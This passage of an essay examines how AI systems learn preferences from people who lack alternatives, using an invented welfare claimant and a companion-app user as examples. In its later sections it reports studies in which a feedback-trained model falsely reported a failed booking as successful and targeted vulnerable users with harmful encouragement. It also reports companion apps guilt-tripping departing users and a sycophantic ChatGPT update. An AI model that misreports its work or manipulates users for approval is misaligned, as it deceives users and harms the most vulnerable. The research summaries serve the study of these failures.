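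People's choices may depend heavily on what they took "moderate" to mean. At the trade-off rates in the first two studies by Dong and colleagues, people would accept roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get an answer four weeks sooner. Someone who imagined a 5 per cent risk might therefore choose the fast answer, and someone who imagined 30 per cent the slow one, even if they agreed about everything else. The question also didn't mention AI, so choosing accuracy doesn't show that someone wanted a human to decide.

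In the other choice, a claimant called Sarah has missed an appointment and explained why. Her work coach can either sanction her, to treat everyone consistently, or use discretion and let her off. Sixty-eight per cent preferred discretion. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the DWP, which has arguably emphasised consistency, may be out of step with claimants. But discretion also spared Sarah the sanction, so some people may have wanted her to keep her money. A second version, in which the rules protect Sarah and the coach uses discretion to sanction her, would show how many people like discretion itself.

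Outsiders' priorities are sometimes close to claimants' own. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) asked 4,004 people in 2025 whether it should prioritise accurate or quick payments. The general population chose accuracy by 55 per cent to 26, and the department's customers, who include people helping someone else with a claim, chose it by 59 to 32.

The gap was a little wider on a question about personal data. In the next wave of the survey, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) found that 72 per cent of people who received no benefits would put accurate payments ahead of limiting data collection, compared with 65 per cent of recipients. Non-recipients may find that easier to say because most of the data would not be theirs.

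Disagreement among claimants is a bigger problem for anyone choosing on their behalf. If an official relied on the survey by Tomlinson and colleagues and put everyone through the slow process, 44 of every 100 people would get the option they had rejected. Knowing more about each person would help only a little. Among claimants whose health or disability limited their daily activities a lot, 62 per cent chose the slow process, compared with 52 per cent of those without such limits. It was chosen by 58 per cent of white claimants and 49 per cent of claimants from ethnic minorities. The exact figures for all claimants may differ, because the researchers weighted the sample to resemble UK adults in general.

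Dong and colleagues expected to find distinct types of people in their British data, each trading speed against accuracy differently, but no division into types fitted clearly better than the others. So an office probably couldn't sort claimants into a few types and give each a suitable process.

The service could let each claimant choose between speed and accuracy, so it would not need to predict which they prefer. It can't do the same for missed appointments, because a rule that each claimant could opt out of would have little force. Someone has to decide for everybody, and if the majority gets its way, the 32 per cent who wanted consistency won't get it.

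### Knowing what is good for someone

Dong and colleagues counted a guess as accurate if it matched what claimants said. This is the right test of whether outsiders can predict claimants' preferences, but it doesn't show whether outsiders know what is good for them. A pharmacist may know which cough syrup a customer will ask for and also know that it doesn't work. A doctor who is bad at guessing what patients will choose may still know which treatment would cure them.

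The results therefore count more against paternalists who accept Ana's goals and want to correct only how she pursues them. They need to know what her goals are, and the British non-claimants made mistakes about such goals even when they were paid for accuracy. Those mistakes would also suit an office hoping to save money on staff. A paternalist who thinks that some things are good for Ana whatever she wants can ignore the guesses, but needs other evidence of being right.

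The three studies also don't show how well professionals would do, because the people guessing were all ordinary participants recruited online. Ana would be more worried about being overruled by an official. Dong and colleagues note that caseworkers and program managers can learn what users need by seeing many different cases, but may also focus too much on certain performance measures.

The office's figures can still be relevant to Ana's interests. The British participants accepted 5 percentage points more wrongful rejections for a decision one week faster. If they weighed risks in proportion, they treated one wrongful rejection as about as bad as 20 weeks of delay. Suppose the office's records show that a wrongly rejected claimant waits ten weeks for the money. Among 100 claimants, a machine that is a week faster saves 100 weeks of waiting, and its five extra mistakes add 50. Measured only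 in weeks of waiting, the machine is better for claimants than the participants' answers imply.

But Ana could lose her home if she went ten weeks without money, whereas she might get through one week by borrowing from a friend. Anyone trying to judge sensibly therefore also needs her knowledge of what a delay would do to her.

The participants' judgments may also be unreliable. For each week saved, people in the British study accepted twice as many errors as people in the American one. The wait was four weeks in the British study and eight in the American one, so a week was twice as large a share of the wait in Britain. People may have been judging that share rather than what a week was worth to them. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways, including the country and the benefit. If it is right, an adviser could help claimants choose better by explaining what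 a week's delay or a wrongful rejection would mean in practice.

Outsiders have a clearer advantage in seeing how a system treats people as a group. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes Smart Check, an AI program that Amsterdam piloted to select welfare applications for extra scrutiny. The program disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, and the city suspended it in 2025 after criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers. A mother whose application it flagged could not have seen this pattern from her own case. Ana's office could check its assistant for the same fault and correct it.

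## What an AI system can learn from people with no alternative

Instead of relying on anyone's guesses, the office could have its AI system learn from what claimants choose. This is preference learning, which means fitting an AI system's goals to people's choices, ratings or statements. Much of it uses a formula that researchers also apply to how people travel to work or book hotels:

P(a | M) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)), where the sum covers every option b in M

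P(a | M) is the chance that a person picks option a from menu M. The utility u(a) measures how much the person wants a. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, which makes every term positive. The number β measures how consistently the person picks what they want. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the option with the highest utility.

The Bradley–Terry model covers the case where the menu has only two options. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as the predominant approach to learning from comparisons. Developers use it to train language models on people's choices between two replies.

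Ana usually wants a fast decision because she has rent to pay. Suppose she has already paid this month's rent, so she prefers a slower AI decision with more checking to a fast one, and a caseworker to either. Let β be 1.

| Option | Utility | exp(utility) | Chance with two AI options | Chance with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 3 | 20.09 | not available | 84% |
| Slow AI | 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 11% |
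| Fast AI | 0 | 1.00 | 27% | 4% |

The 73 per cent is 2.72 divided by 3.72, and the 84 per cent is 20.09 divided by 23.80. A person is 2.7 times as likely to choose slow AI as fast AI, whether or not a caseworker is also an option. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real people's choices often violate it, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

### What her choices leave out

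Suppose the office records 100 of Ana's decisions between the two AI options, and she picks slow AI 73 times. The utilities in the table fit this record, but they would still fit if the caseworker's utility were −5 or 50, because Ana cannot choose a caseworker and that utility does not enter the sum. Another thousand decisions would allow a more precise estimate of the gap between slow and fast AI, but would provide no information about the utility of a caseworker.

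The record can't show whether slow AI is any good, either. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change how likely Ana is to choose each service, so slow and fast AI could have utilities of 101 and 100, or −9 and −10. She might be choosing between two excellent services or two dreadful ones. If she could leave, the office could compare both services with leaving by seeing how often she left. Because she can't, her choices can help the office decide which of the two services to give her, but they can't show that she approves of the options.

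Even the difference in utility between slow and fast AI is uncertain, because choices reveal only that difference multiplied by β. Someone with a β of 0.5 and a utility difference of 2 would behave exactly like Ana. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that many combinations of goals and ways of acting can produce the same behaviour, so developers must assume something about how people turn wants into choices. If Ana picked slow AI only because she feared that asking for speed would look suspicious, a system that assumed she chose freely would wrongly infer that she likes slow decisions.

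### Assuming a choice she never had

Developers can also be wrong about which options people have. Suppose the office's website still advertises caseworkers, and the developers believe Ana could have seen one. Their system will treat every use of the machine as a decision to turn down a caseworker.

Suppose the system has the correct values for the other two utilities and initially assigns equal probability to caseworker utilities of 3 and −3. If a caseworker were available, Ana would pass her over 16 per cent of the time with a utility of 3 and 99 per cent of the time with a utility of −3. A system that wrongly includes a caseworker on the menu therefore multiplies the odds that Ana dislikes caseworkers by about 6.3 each time she uses the machine. After three decisions, the odds are about 250 to 1. They would have stayed even if the system had used the correct menu.

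*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021; first presented at a 2020 workshop) introduced the analysis of this error. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot wrongly assumes he also noticed a cheaper, bigger pack, so it infers that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

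Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of the error in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot the best available route across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred the person's goals and planned its own route. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done if it had known the person's actual options, so negative regret means the error helped.

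| The robot's mistake about the menu | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds unavailable options, including the best one | No | 0.23 |
| Does both, and adds the best one | No | 2.06 |

Ana's case belongs in the fourth row. The system is wrong about caseworkers but correctly learns that she prefers slow AI to fast AI. The fifth row would apply if the developers also forgot about fast AI. They would then think that her only alternative was a caseworker and that she chose slow AI instead, so the system would learn nothing true about her.

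Regret varied widely between trials. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot often planned an equally good route anyway. Each row covers only 24 trials. The worst result in the last row was 24.7, so a few very bad trials account for much of that row's average.

Freedman and colleagues suggested that developers should err towards assuming that people have many options, since wrongly including extra options did no harm on average when the person could already choose the best one. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, advised the opposite. They proved that, if people always pick their best available option, a robot that assumes they have more options than they do can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes they have fewer will at worst learn nothing.

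A person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee may be unable to keep the cup level. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept it level, it concludes that they want to spill the coffee. In a study with ten students, a method that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements estimated the students' goals more accurately than one that assumed they could make any movement.

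Jonnavittula and Losey's advice seems safer for people with no acceptable alternative, because the option they would most prefer is probably the one they weren't offered. A system that assumes Ana had only two AI options will learn nothing about her view of caseworkers, which is better than confidently inferring that she dislikes them. The office must then treat her view as unknown, because a planner who enters zero for the value of caseworkers when the system has no estimate would reintroduce the error.

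### When Ana marks the caseworker down

So far, Ana has wanted a caseworker, but the data have not shown it. Adaptation would change what she wants. Suppose that being unable to have a caseworker lowers its utility for her from 3 to 0.5. She now sincerely prefers slow AI, which has a utility of 1, to a caseworker.

The office's records would look the same, because she would still pick slow AI over fast AI 73 per cent of the time. A survey would not reveal the change either. If a researcher asked her to choose between a caseworker and slow AI, she would honestly pick the caseworker 38 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent before she adapted. Elster and Colburn would ask whether the mark-down discredits her preference, but that is a separate question.

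Suppose the office makes a caseworker available, and the mark-down halves every month. The table compares Ana with a claimant who has never adapted and gives caseworkers a utility of 0.5.

| Months with a caseworker available | Ana's remaining mark-down | Ana picks the caseworker | The other claimant picks the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 61% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 74% | 31% |
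| 3 | 0.31 | 80% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.04 | 84% | 31% |

On the first day, nobody could tell the two apart. If an office had offered caseworkers once and cancelled the scheme after 69 per cent of such claimants declined, it would have treated both alike. To distinguish them, the office has to keep the caseworker available and repeat the question. The monthly halving is invented, and a real mark-down might fade more slowly or not at all.

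A rising share would not prove that Ana had adapted to the machine, because she remembers slow, rude caseworkers and may discover that the new ones are better. When she changed her mind could help show why. If she rated caseworkers poorly because she couldn't get one, she might rate them higher as soon as she believed they were coming back, whereas she would have to meet one to find out that they had improved.

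The trial would also have to give her enough experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average over time, the observer can generally infer which action the learner prefers in each situation, but not how the learner ranks the others. Under stronger assumptions, the accuracy of the inference depends on how often the learner encounters each situation. A claimant who sees a caseworker once in six months therefore provides little evidence.

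### Who gets the longer menu

The office can't learn how claimants choose between caseworkers and machines unless some claimants can have a caseworker. How the office selects those claimants also matters. Suppose it offers a caseworker to 200 of its 1,000 claimants, and 160 accept. If it picked the 200 at random, it can estimate that about 80 per cent of all claimants would accept.

If staff instead made the offer to people who had complained about the machine, the other 800 might respond quite differently. The office would then know only that between 160 and 960 of the 1,000 would accept. If it had never offered anyone a caseworker, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

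In *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, Wang (2026) gives a general method for calculating such limits from how often people see each menu and what they pick. Wang also proves that when menus depend on people's preferences, rational people can produce any pattern of choices. In one example, a delivery app adds an expensive sushi restaurant mainly to the feeds of sushi lovers. An older sushi restaurant gets 10 per cent of the orders placed from feeds without the new restaurant and 90 per cent of those placed from feeds with it, even though the new restaurant has changed nobody's mind.

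Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, found this problem in real hotel booking data, which made people seem to care more about price than they did. Many users saw hotels that suited them and then picked the cheapest. One of the paper's corrections gives more weight to people who saw options that people like them were unlikely to see. If a type of claimant had a one in ten chance of being offered a caseworker, the office would count ten times each such claimant who got the offer. This works only if the office knows what determined the offers, and it can't help with a group that had no chance of getting one.

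The comparisons must also connect the options. If some claimants compare a caseworker with a telephone adviser while others compare slow AI with fast AI, we cannot learn whether people prefer a caseworker to slow AI, however many answers we collect. Pukdee and colleagues show that poorly connected comparisons make learned scores less accurate. They trained a scoring model on each of four real sets of comparisons, then tested all four models on pairs like those in one of the sets. Of the three models trained on the other sets, the one with the best-connected data ranked 78 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 74 and 75 per cent for the other two.

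### Better questions

Developers can offer too narrow a range of replies to learn what people want, even when nobody depends on their service. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferred replies with the replies of 21 language models. The models' English replies matched the values of only 41 per cent of people. People who want a religious reply can't show it if every reply on offer is secular.

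Zhang and colleagues found that they could widen the choice simply by asking one model to write four replies representing diverse values. On average, the share of reply sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on choices from these sets were much better at learning the intended values. Because another AI model made those choices and judged the results, the experiment shows that more varied replies make more preferences learnable, but it doesn't show that users were happier.

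People may also struggle to answer forced comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people with several priorities that can conflict. Someone might want an automated rule to save the most lives but also to save her mother. In the paper's simulations, a system needed considerably fewer questions to learn people's preferences when they could say they were undecided.

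They also point out that some priorities concern a whole rule. Ana may want the office to spread mistakes fairly across claimants, but a question about her own case can't capture this. Rejecting both options is also different from being undecided, so the office would need a separate answer for people who reject both, such as "I prefer slow AI, but neither is acceptable".

An open question would let her name something missing from the menu. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant sourced claims and others meant expert opinion. Most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. The answers averaged only 40 words and probably reflect whatever was on people's minds, so a claimant who didn't mention caseworkers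 to the office might still want one. Someone who had adapted would be especially unlikely to mention them.

### Telling an AI system or showing it

If Ana's words and choices both have gaps, it would help to know which is the better guide. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another copy the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because the predictions could determine their bonuses.

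The copy of Claude given the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy given the instructions was right 71 per cent. Two choices could be as useful as the instructions, provided they weren't between obviously unequal lotteries. The advantage was modest, since Claude was right 65 per cent of the time with no information about the person.

People mainly seemed to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two methods tied for the rest. People were poor judges of which suited them. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the more accurate copy, which is not clearly better than chance.

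These results don't carry over easily to Ana. Everyone in the experiment could choose either lottery, and Ellis and Huang judged the AI by whether it predicted later choices of the same kind. A system that always predicted slow AI would predict 73 per cent of Ana's decisions correctly without knowing that she wanted a caseworker. If she wrote "I would rather see a person", the system would learn something that no record of her choices could contain. Her words would still be a poor guide if she had adapted or was afraid. Ellis and Huang leave to future research the cases where people's stated preferences differ from their choices, for example because they want to look good.

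The choice of AI model could also affect how much weight the system gives her words. When the two kinds of information led to different predictions, Claude, given both, followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An office that changed supplier might therefore unintentionally change how closely its system follows what claimants write.

### Whose preferences to collect

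Asking people costs money, so developers increasingly have AI models guess what people would prefer. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how to spend a limited budget for real answers. Its method prioritises a question if the AI's guess is likely to be wrong, if the person belongs to a group that the developers want to favour, or if the existing data represent that person badly.

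The developers score each person from 0 to 1 on how accurately the data represent them. With the main setting that favours badly represented people, a question to someone who scores 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question to someone who scores 0.9. They can also double the weight of a chosen group.

They tested this on simulated people with written profiles and synthetic preferences. Buying real answers for 20 per cent of the comparisons gave a model 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement it would get from real answers to all of them. The best competing method achieved 50 to 59 per cent. Compared with treating everyone equally, giving a group priority made the data 3.7 to 4.1 percentage points more accurate for that group and 0.1 to 0.2 points less accurate on average.

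An office could use this method to give extra attention to claimants who have no alternative, rather than discounting their answers. But Ding and colleagues treat each pair of replies as fixed, so collecting more answers only gives a more accurate record of which reply people prefer. If both replies in every pair come from the machine, the office could ask Ana every question it has and still not find out that she wants a caseworker.

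## AI services that create the dependence themselves

So far Ana's preferences have come from her rent, the caseworkers she remembers and the options her office left her. But talking to an AI system every day can also change what a person wants. A developer who then trains the system on that person's reactions is partly measuring the system's own influence. This can happen unintentionally, even in a service people join freely, such as a companion chatbot.

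Ben, an invented user, pays for a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend. He stays if s ≥ a − c, where s is what he gets from the app, a is how good he thinks his best alternative is, and c is the burden of leaving. At first, s is 6, a is 8 for evenings with friends, and c is 1. Since 6 is less than 8 − 1, he cancels.

The company could have kept him by improving the app until it was worth 8. It would also have kept him if talking to the app had lowered his opinion of his friends from 8 to 6, or if he had come to feel guilty about leaving, so that c rose to 3. The company's records would show one retained customer in all three cases. If the company trains the app to maximise retention, the training rewards all three equally and will favour whichever is easiest. Ratings have a similar weakness, because people who expect less are easier to please.

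### Which Ben should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. Developers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI system's actions can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. No way of treating Bob is best under both his original and his new preferences, a situation the paper calls normative ambiguity.

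The same thing can happen to Ben over three evenings. At first he scores an evening absorbed in the app at −1. After one such evening, he scores it at +1 from then on. He always scores an evening without the app at 0.

| Whose ranking the developer uses | The app leaves Ben alone | The app draws him in every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's at the start | 0 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| Ben's on each evening | 0 | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 |
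| Ben's at the end | 0 | +1 + 1 + 1 = +3 |

Each row is a way of respecting Ben's preferences, but what the app should do depends on the row. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to using the ranking people have at each moment. The usual way of training language models on people's ratings may be closer to using the ranking people have at the end, after a persuasive system has already influenced them.

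Using Ben's original ranking can also go wrong. If he was already hooked when the developer first asked him, the app would keep drawing him in even after he wanted to stop. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that stuck to his original ranking would push him into that life and keep him there.

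We can't tell from the numbers alone which ranking should count. Ben's table would also fit a child who hates the first week of piano practice and then loves it, and few people would tell the teacher to stop. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. Whether the influence is legitimate depends on facts that the rankings don't include, such as whether the child likes the piano because she can now play it or because the teacher has turned her against her other hobbies.

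How far ahead the system plans also matters. If the developer adds up Ben's scores evening by evening, drawing him in gives a total of −1 after one evening, 0 after two and +1 after three. For a simple case with one irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues proved that a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if it would raise the person's long-run average score. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem, because clickbait raises the score immediately and loses the user's trust later.

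They compared eight possible goals for such a system and found that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. One cautious goal allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. That would protect Ben, but it would also stop the piano lessons, because the child objects in the first week.

### Training on approval

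Experiments soon showed that training on approval could produce this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who asked for help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

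In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see that it had. Honest reports of the error tended to get bad ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Elster's fox talked himself out of wanting the grapes, but here the assistant talked the user out of wanting the trip and got a better rating as a result.

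In another version, only 2 per cent of the users seeking help with personal problems would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. A developer who looked at average users would have seen little wrong, and the users the model harmed gave it good ratings.

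The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harm. Removing conversations that another AI model flagged as harmful helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, the results show that such training can cause harm but not how often it does so in real products. A few months later, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which used ratings from real users, made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable.

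*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. For all three risks, conversations that the models classed as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

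Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Many of them had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. So users seem to give lower ratings mainly when they notice the harm. Similarly, Amartya Sen's patients, who were very ill but thought they were healthy, would presumably have rated their clinic well.

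Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over people's judgements, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest had little effect on the problem. This is more reassuring than the 2024 experiments, but the preference model offered little protection even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

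Users rated whole conversations, so nobody knows whether they would have liked a more careful reply just as much. They may also have wanted to hand over a decision and been right to do so.

### How often people come to rely on chatbots

Severe cases are rare. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry this risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

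In the conversations with the most severe reliance, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support appeared to have collapsed. These people may have nearly as few ways to leave as Ana. But the researchers counted conversations rather than people and didn't track anyone across conversations, so they can't say how many users are in this position or whether Claude helped to put them there.

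They also deliberately leave a person's options out of their definition of disempowerment. Someone in prison can count as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. Ana could too, even though she has no caseworker. A low rate of disempowerment therefore wouldn't show that people have acceptable alternatives.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

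People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Most participants used it lightly. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people so dependent that they ask a chatbot whether to shower.

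Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those randomly assigned the expressive voice were less dependent than those assigned text, and those assigned personal topics were less dependent than those free to choose. Warmth and personal conversation may therefore be less of a problem than critics fear. But because Fang and colleagues compared people who talked for equal times, this result leaves out any effect the voice had by keeping people talking. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

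### When Ben says goodbye

Some companion apps make leaving harder by pressuring users who say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used GPT-4o to pose as a user on six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies tried to stop the user leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, did this in none of its replies.

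The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot wished them a peaceful day, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even when it pretended to grab their arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

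Curiosity and anger helped explain why people continued the conversation, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would count all of these replies, including complaints.

These tactics may be bad for business in the long run, so a company that looked far enough ahead might drop them. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app. However, someone who has spent 15 minutes with a chatbot can quit much more easily than someone who has confided in one every night for a year.

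### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-known case of users asking a company to keep an AI system involves GPT-4o, the flattering model from the April 2025 update. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT that August, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company changed its mind within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

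On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's reason was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day. But OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, so if the figure covers all users, most of them couldn't have chosen it. And 0.1 per cent of hundreds of millions of users could still be several hundred thousand people.

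Software developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access is due to end on 14 January 2027.

Eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, supporters who call their campaign Keep4o were still asking for the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes their latest efforts. Some wanted OpenAI to restore the model. In October a supporter known as BlueBeba suggested instead that OpenAI publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people could run it. OpenAI could keep its training data and methods secret and wouldn't have to run the service itself. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a finished dish without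 the recipe. Another supporter insisted that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

Someone who favors deferring to stated preferences would restore the model, or at least give these people the time they asked for. They had about six months between the first withdrawal and the second, but only two weeks' notice of the final date. Deference is less helpful in deciding how long OpenAI should have kept offering the model, because respecting someone's wish for a product doesn't normally oblige a company to sell it forever.

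A paternalist who welcomed the retirement for ending an unhealthy attachment would need evidence that the attachment was harming these users and that losing the model would help them. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues followed people who had lost a model. For someone with nobody else to talk to, suddenly losing the model could easily be worse than the attachment. A more careful paternalist would keep the model available for a while, train it to flatter less, and have it encourage users to find other support, much as Anthropic asks Claude to do.

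BlueBeba's proposal to publish the weights is a structural remedy, because it would end OpenAI's sole control over something these people value. Portability laws can let users take their conversations elsewhere, but not the model. Once the weights were published, however, OpenAI couldn't recall the model or correct its flattery, and users who couldn't run it themselves would depend on another company, which could add manipulative goodbyes. A more modest remedy would be for OpenAI to promise a minimum period of availability when it launches a model, so that people know how long they can count on it before they get attached.

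### Free to join, painful to leave

These users chose ChatGPT, could cancel at any time and could try a rival chatbot, whereas Ana would lose £800 a month if she left. Most people who missed GPT-4o were probably annoyed rather than seriously harmed, so they were not dependent on it in the sense used here. That is a good reason to be less suspicious of what they say they want.

But a person who joins freely may still find it hard to leave later. When Ben signs up, he compares the app with the friends he has at the time. A year later he may have fewer friends and find it painful to stop. If the app drove them away, the company resembles Zimmerman's kidnapper, who created the need that made his job offer attractive. If Ben lost his friends for other reasons and the app filled the gap, the company is more like the second factory owner, who found the man already stranded. Ben might give the same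 survey answers in either case, and the company's own data may be the only evidence of what happened.

Attachment isn't a sign that something has gone wrong, either. People grieve for pets, miss a favourite teacher and stay loyal to a local pub when there is a better one nearby. In the inequality, c is also high for a good friendship, because losing a friend hurts. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself. A housebound woman who talks to a chatbot every evening may have found the best company available to her.

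It makes more sense to object to how a company made leaving harder. Colburn's test for covert influence is useful here: whether a person would keep a preference after learning what caused it. Ben would probably lose interest in the app's "one more thing" if he knew the app said it to keep him online, but he might still enjoy the app's sense of humour after learning that thousands of ratings had shaped it.

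### Limits on changing what people want

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and proposes limits on how they may do it. One limit concerns the size and speed of the change. Developers would compare how a person's preferences develop with the system and under a baseline, then cap the difference at each step and in total:

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every step t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

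Δ(t) is the difference at step t, δ is the most the developers allow at any one step, and B is the most they allow over the whole period. Suppose Ben's preference for the app over his friends would be 1 point stronger each month than under the baseline. If δ is 2 and B is 6, every month stays within δ, but the total exceeds B in the seventh month. A limit on single conversations would miss this kind of slow change.

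For an educational system, *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline could be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils want. The paper concedes that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. If Ben were already hooked, a strict limit on changing his preferences might stop an app from helping him want to see his friends again.

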